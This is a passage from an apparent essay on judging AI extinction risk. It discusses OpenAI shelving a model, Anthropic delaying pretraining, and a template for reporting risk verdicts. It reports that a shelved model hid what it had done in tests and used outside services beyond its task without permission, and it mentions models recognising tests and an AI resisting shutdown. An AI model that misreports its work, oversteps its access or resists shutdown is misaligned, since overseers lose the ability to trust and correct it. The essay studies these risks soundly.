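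Tobacco is a well-chosen warning, but its danger turned out to be real. Makers of harmless products have presumably asked for evidence too, and fewer people remember them, so an assessor can't infer from a company's demand for evidence that its product is dangerous. The case for making companies disclose what they know is much stronger, because it doesn't depend on how the evidence turns out. The tobacco example gives less support to restrictions on building AI, which need their own estimate of r.

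### Two decisions without proof

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tried to hide what it had or hadn't done, and took actions in outside services that went beyond its task, without asking permission.

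OpenAI could make this decision without an argument about human extinction, because its tests had shown the behaviour that concerned it and holding the model back cost fairly little. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the next models appeared seven weeks later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that shelving the model cost $500 million and avoided 90% of a possible $10 billion in harm. Shelving it would be worthwhile if the probability of that harm were above 0.5/(0.9 × 10), or about 6%. A developer that had seen the model deceive its testers could easily think serious harm at least that likely.

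Anthropic had less direct evidence for its decision. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. He said the company wanted to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

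Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. In the AI Futures Project's model, however, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to Lifland, because Anthropic's other research continues. The forecasters think this estimate is slightly too low. They expect a larger effect from Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, which would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI progress.

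Someone who supports the delay only because it gives people more time should therefore be disappointed. But Anthropic's stated purpose was to make the next model harder to steal and better aligned, and the forecast doesn't measure either. The delay could be worthwhile if six weeks of work closed a serious security gap. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic could help establish whether it did.

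Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is a serious commitment, but readers can't check it without knowing what evidence would change the company's mind. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good choices can make the risks very small.

### How to report a verdict

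A verdict should include enough information for a reader to check it, disagree with specific parts and tell when it is out of date. The assessor invented the figures in this verdict.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | AI will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control by 2100 |
| Confidence range | 1% to 15% |
| Basis | Surveys of broad expert groups for the low end, her own estimate of each step for the high end |
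| Open defeaters | Training may produce acceptable goals; good test results may come from models that recognise tests |
| What would raise it | Safety methods work less well on each new generation of models |
| What would lower it | Two generations of models behave equally well with and without clues that they are in a test |
| What it means for decisions | Adopt the reporting rules (threshold 0.01%); undecided on the one-year pause (threshold 2%) |
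| Review | 1 June 2027, or sooner if an AI system copies itself and resists shutdown outside a test |

The range should cover the estimates she gets from different reasonable methods, including any correction for the chance that an argument is flawed. She should list defeaters of both the reassuring and the alarming arguments, and describe what would change her mind specifically enough that someone else could tell whether it had happened. Barrett and colleagues also ask decision-makers to record what they don't understand and whether it matters. For example, she might write that she can't follow the research on interpreting a model's internal workings and has relied on someone who can.

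A verdict that a system is safe may also need to state the conditions it depends on. Hafver and colleagues allow an assessor to assume something she can't control, if it is reasonable to demand that somebody else control it. For example, she might find a model safe on condition that the developer keeps its weights secure. She should say who is responsible for that and how anyone would notice a failure.

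The review date should reflect how quickly the evidence changes. A verdict about a bridge might last for years, but six months is a long time for a verdict that relies on what AI models can't do. If nobody has reviewed the verdict by that date, readers should treat it as expired.
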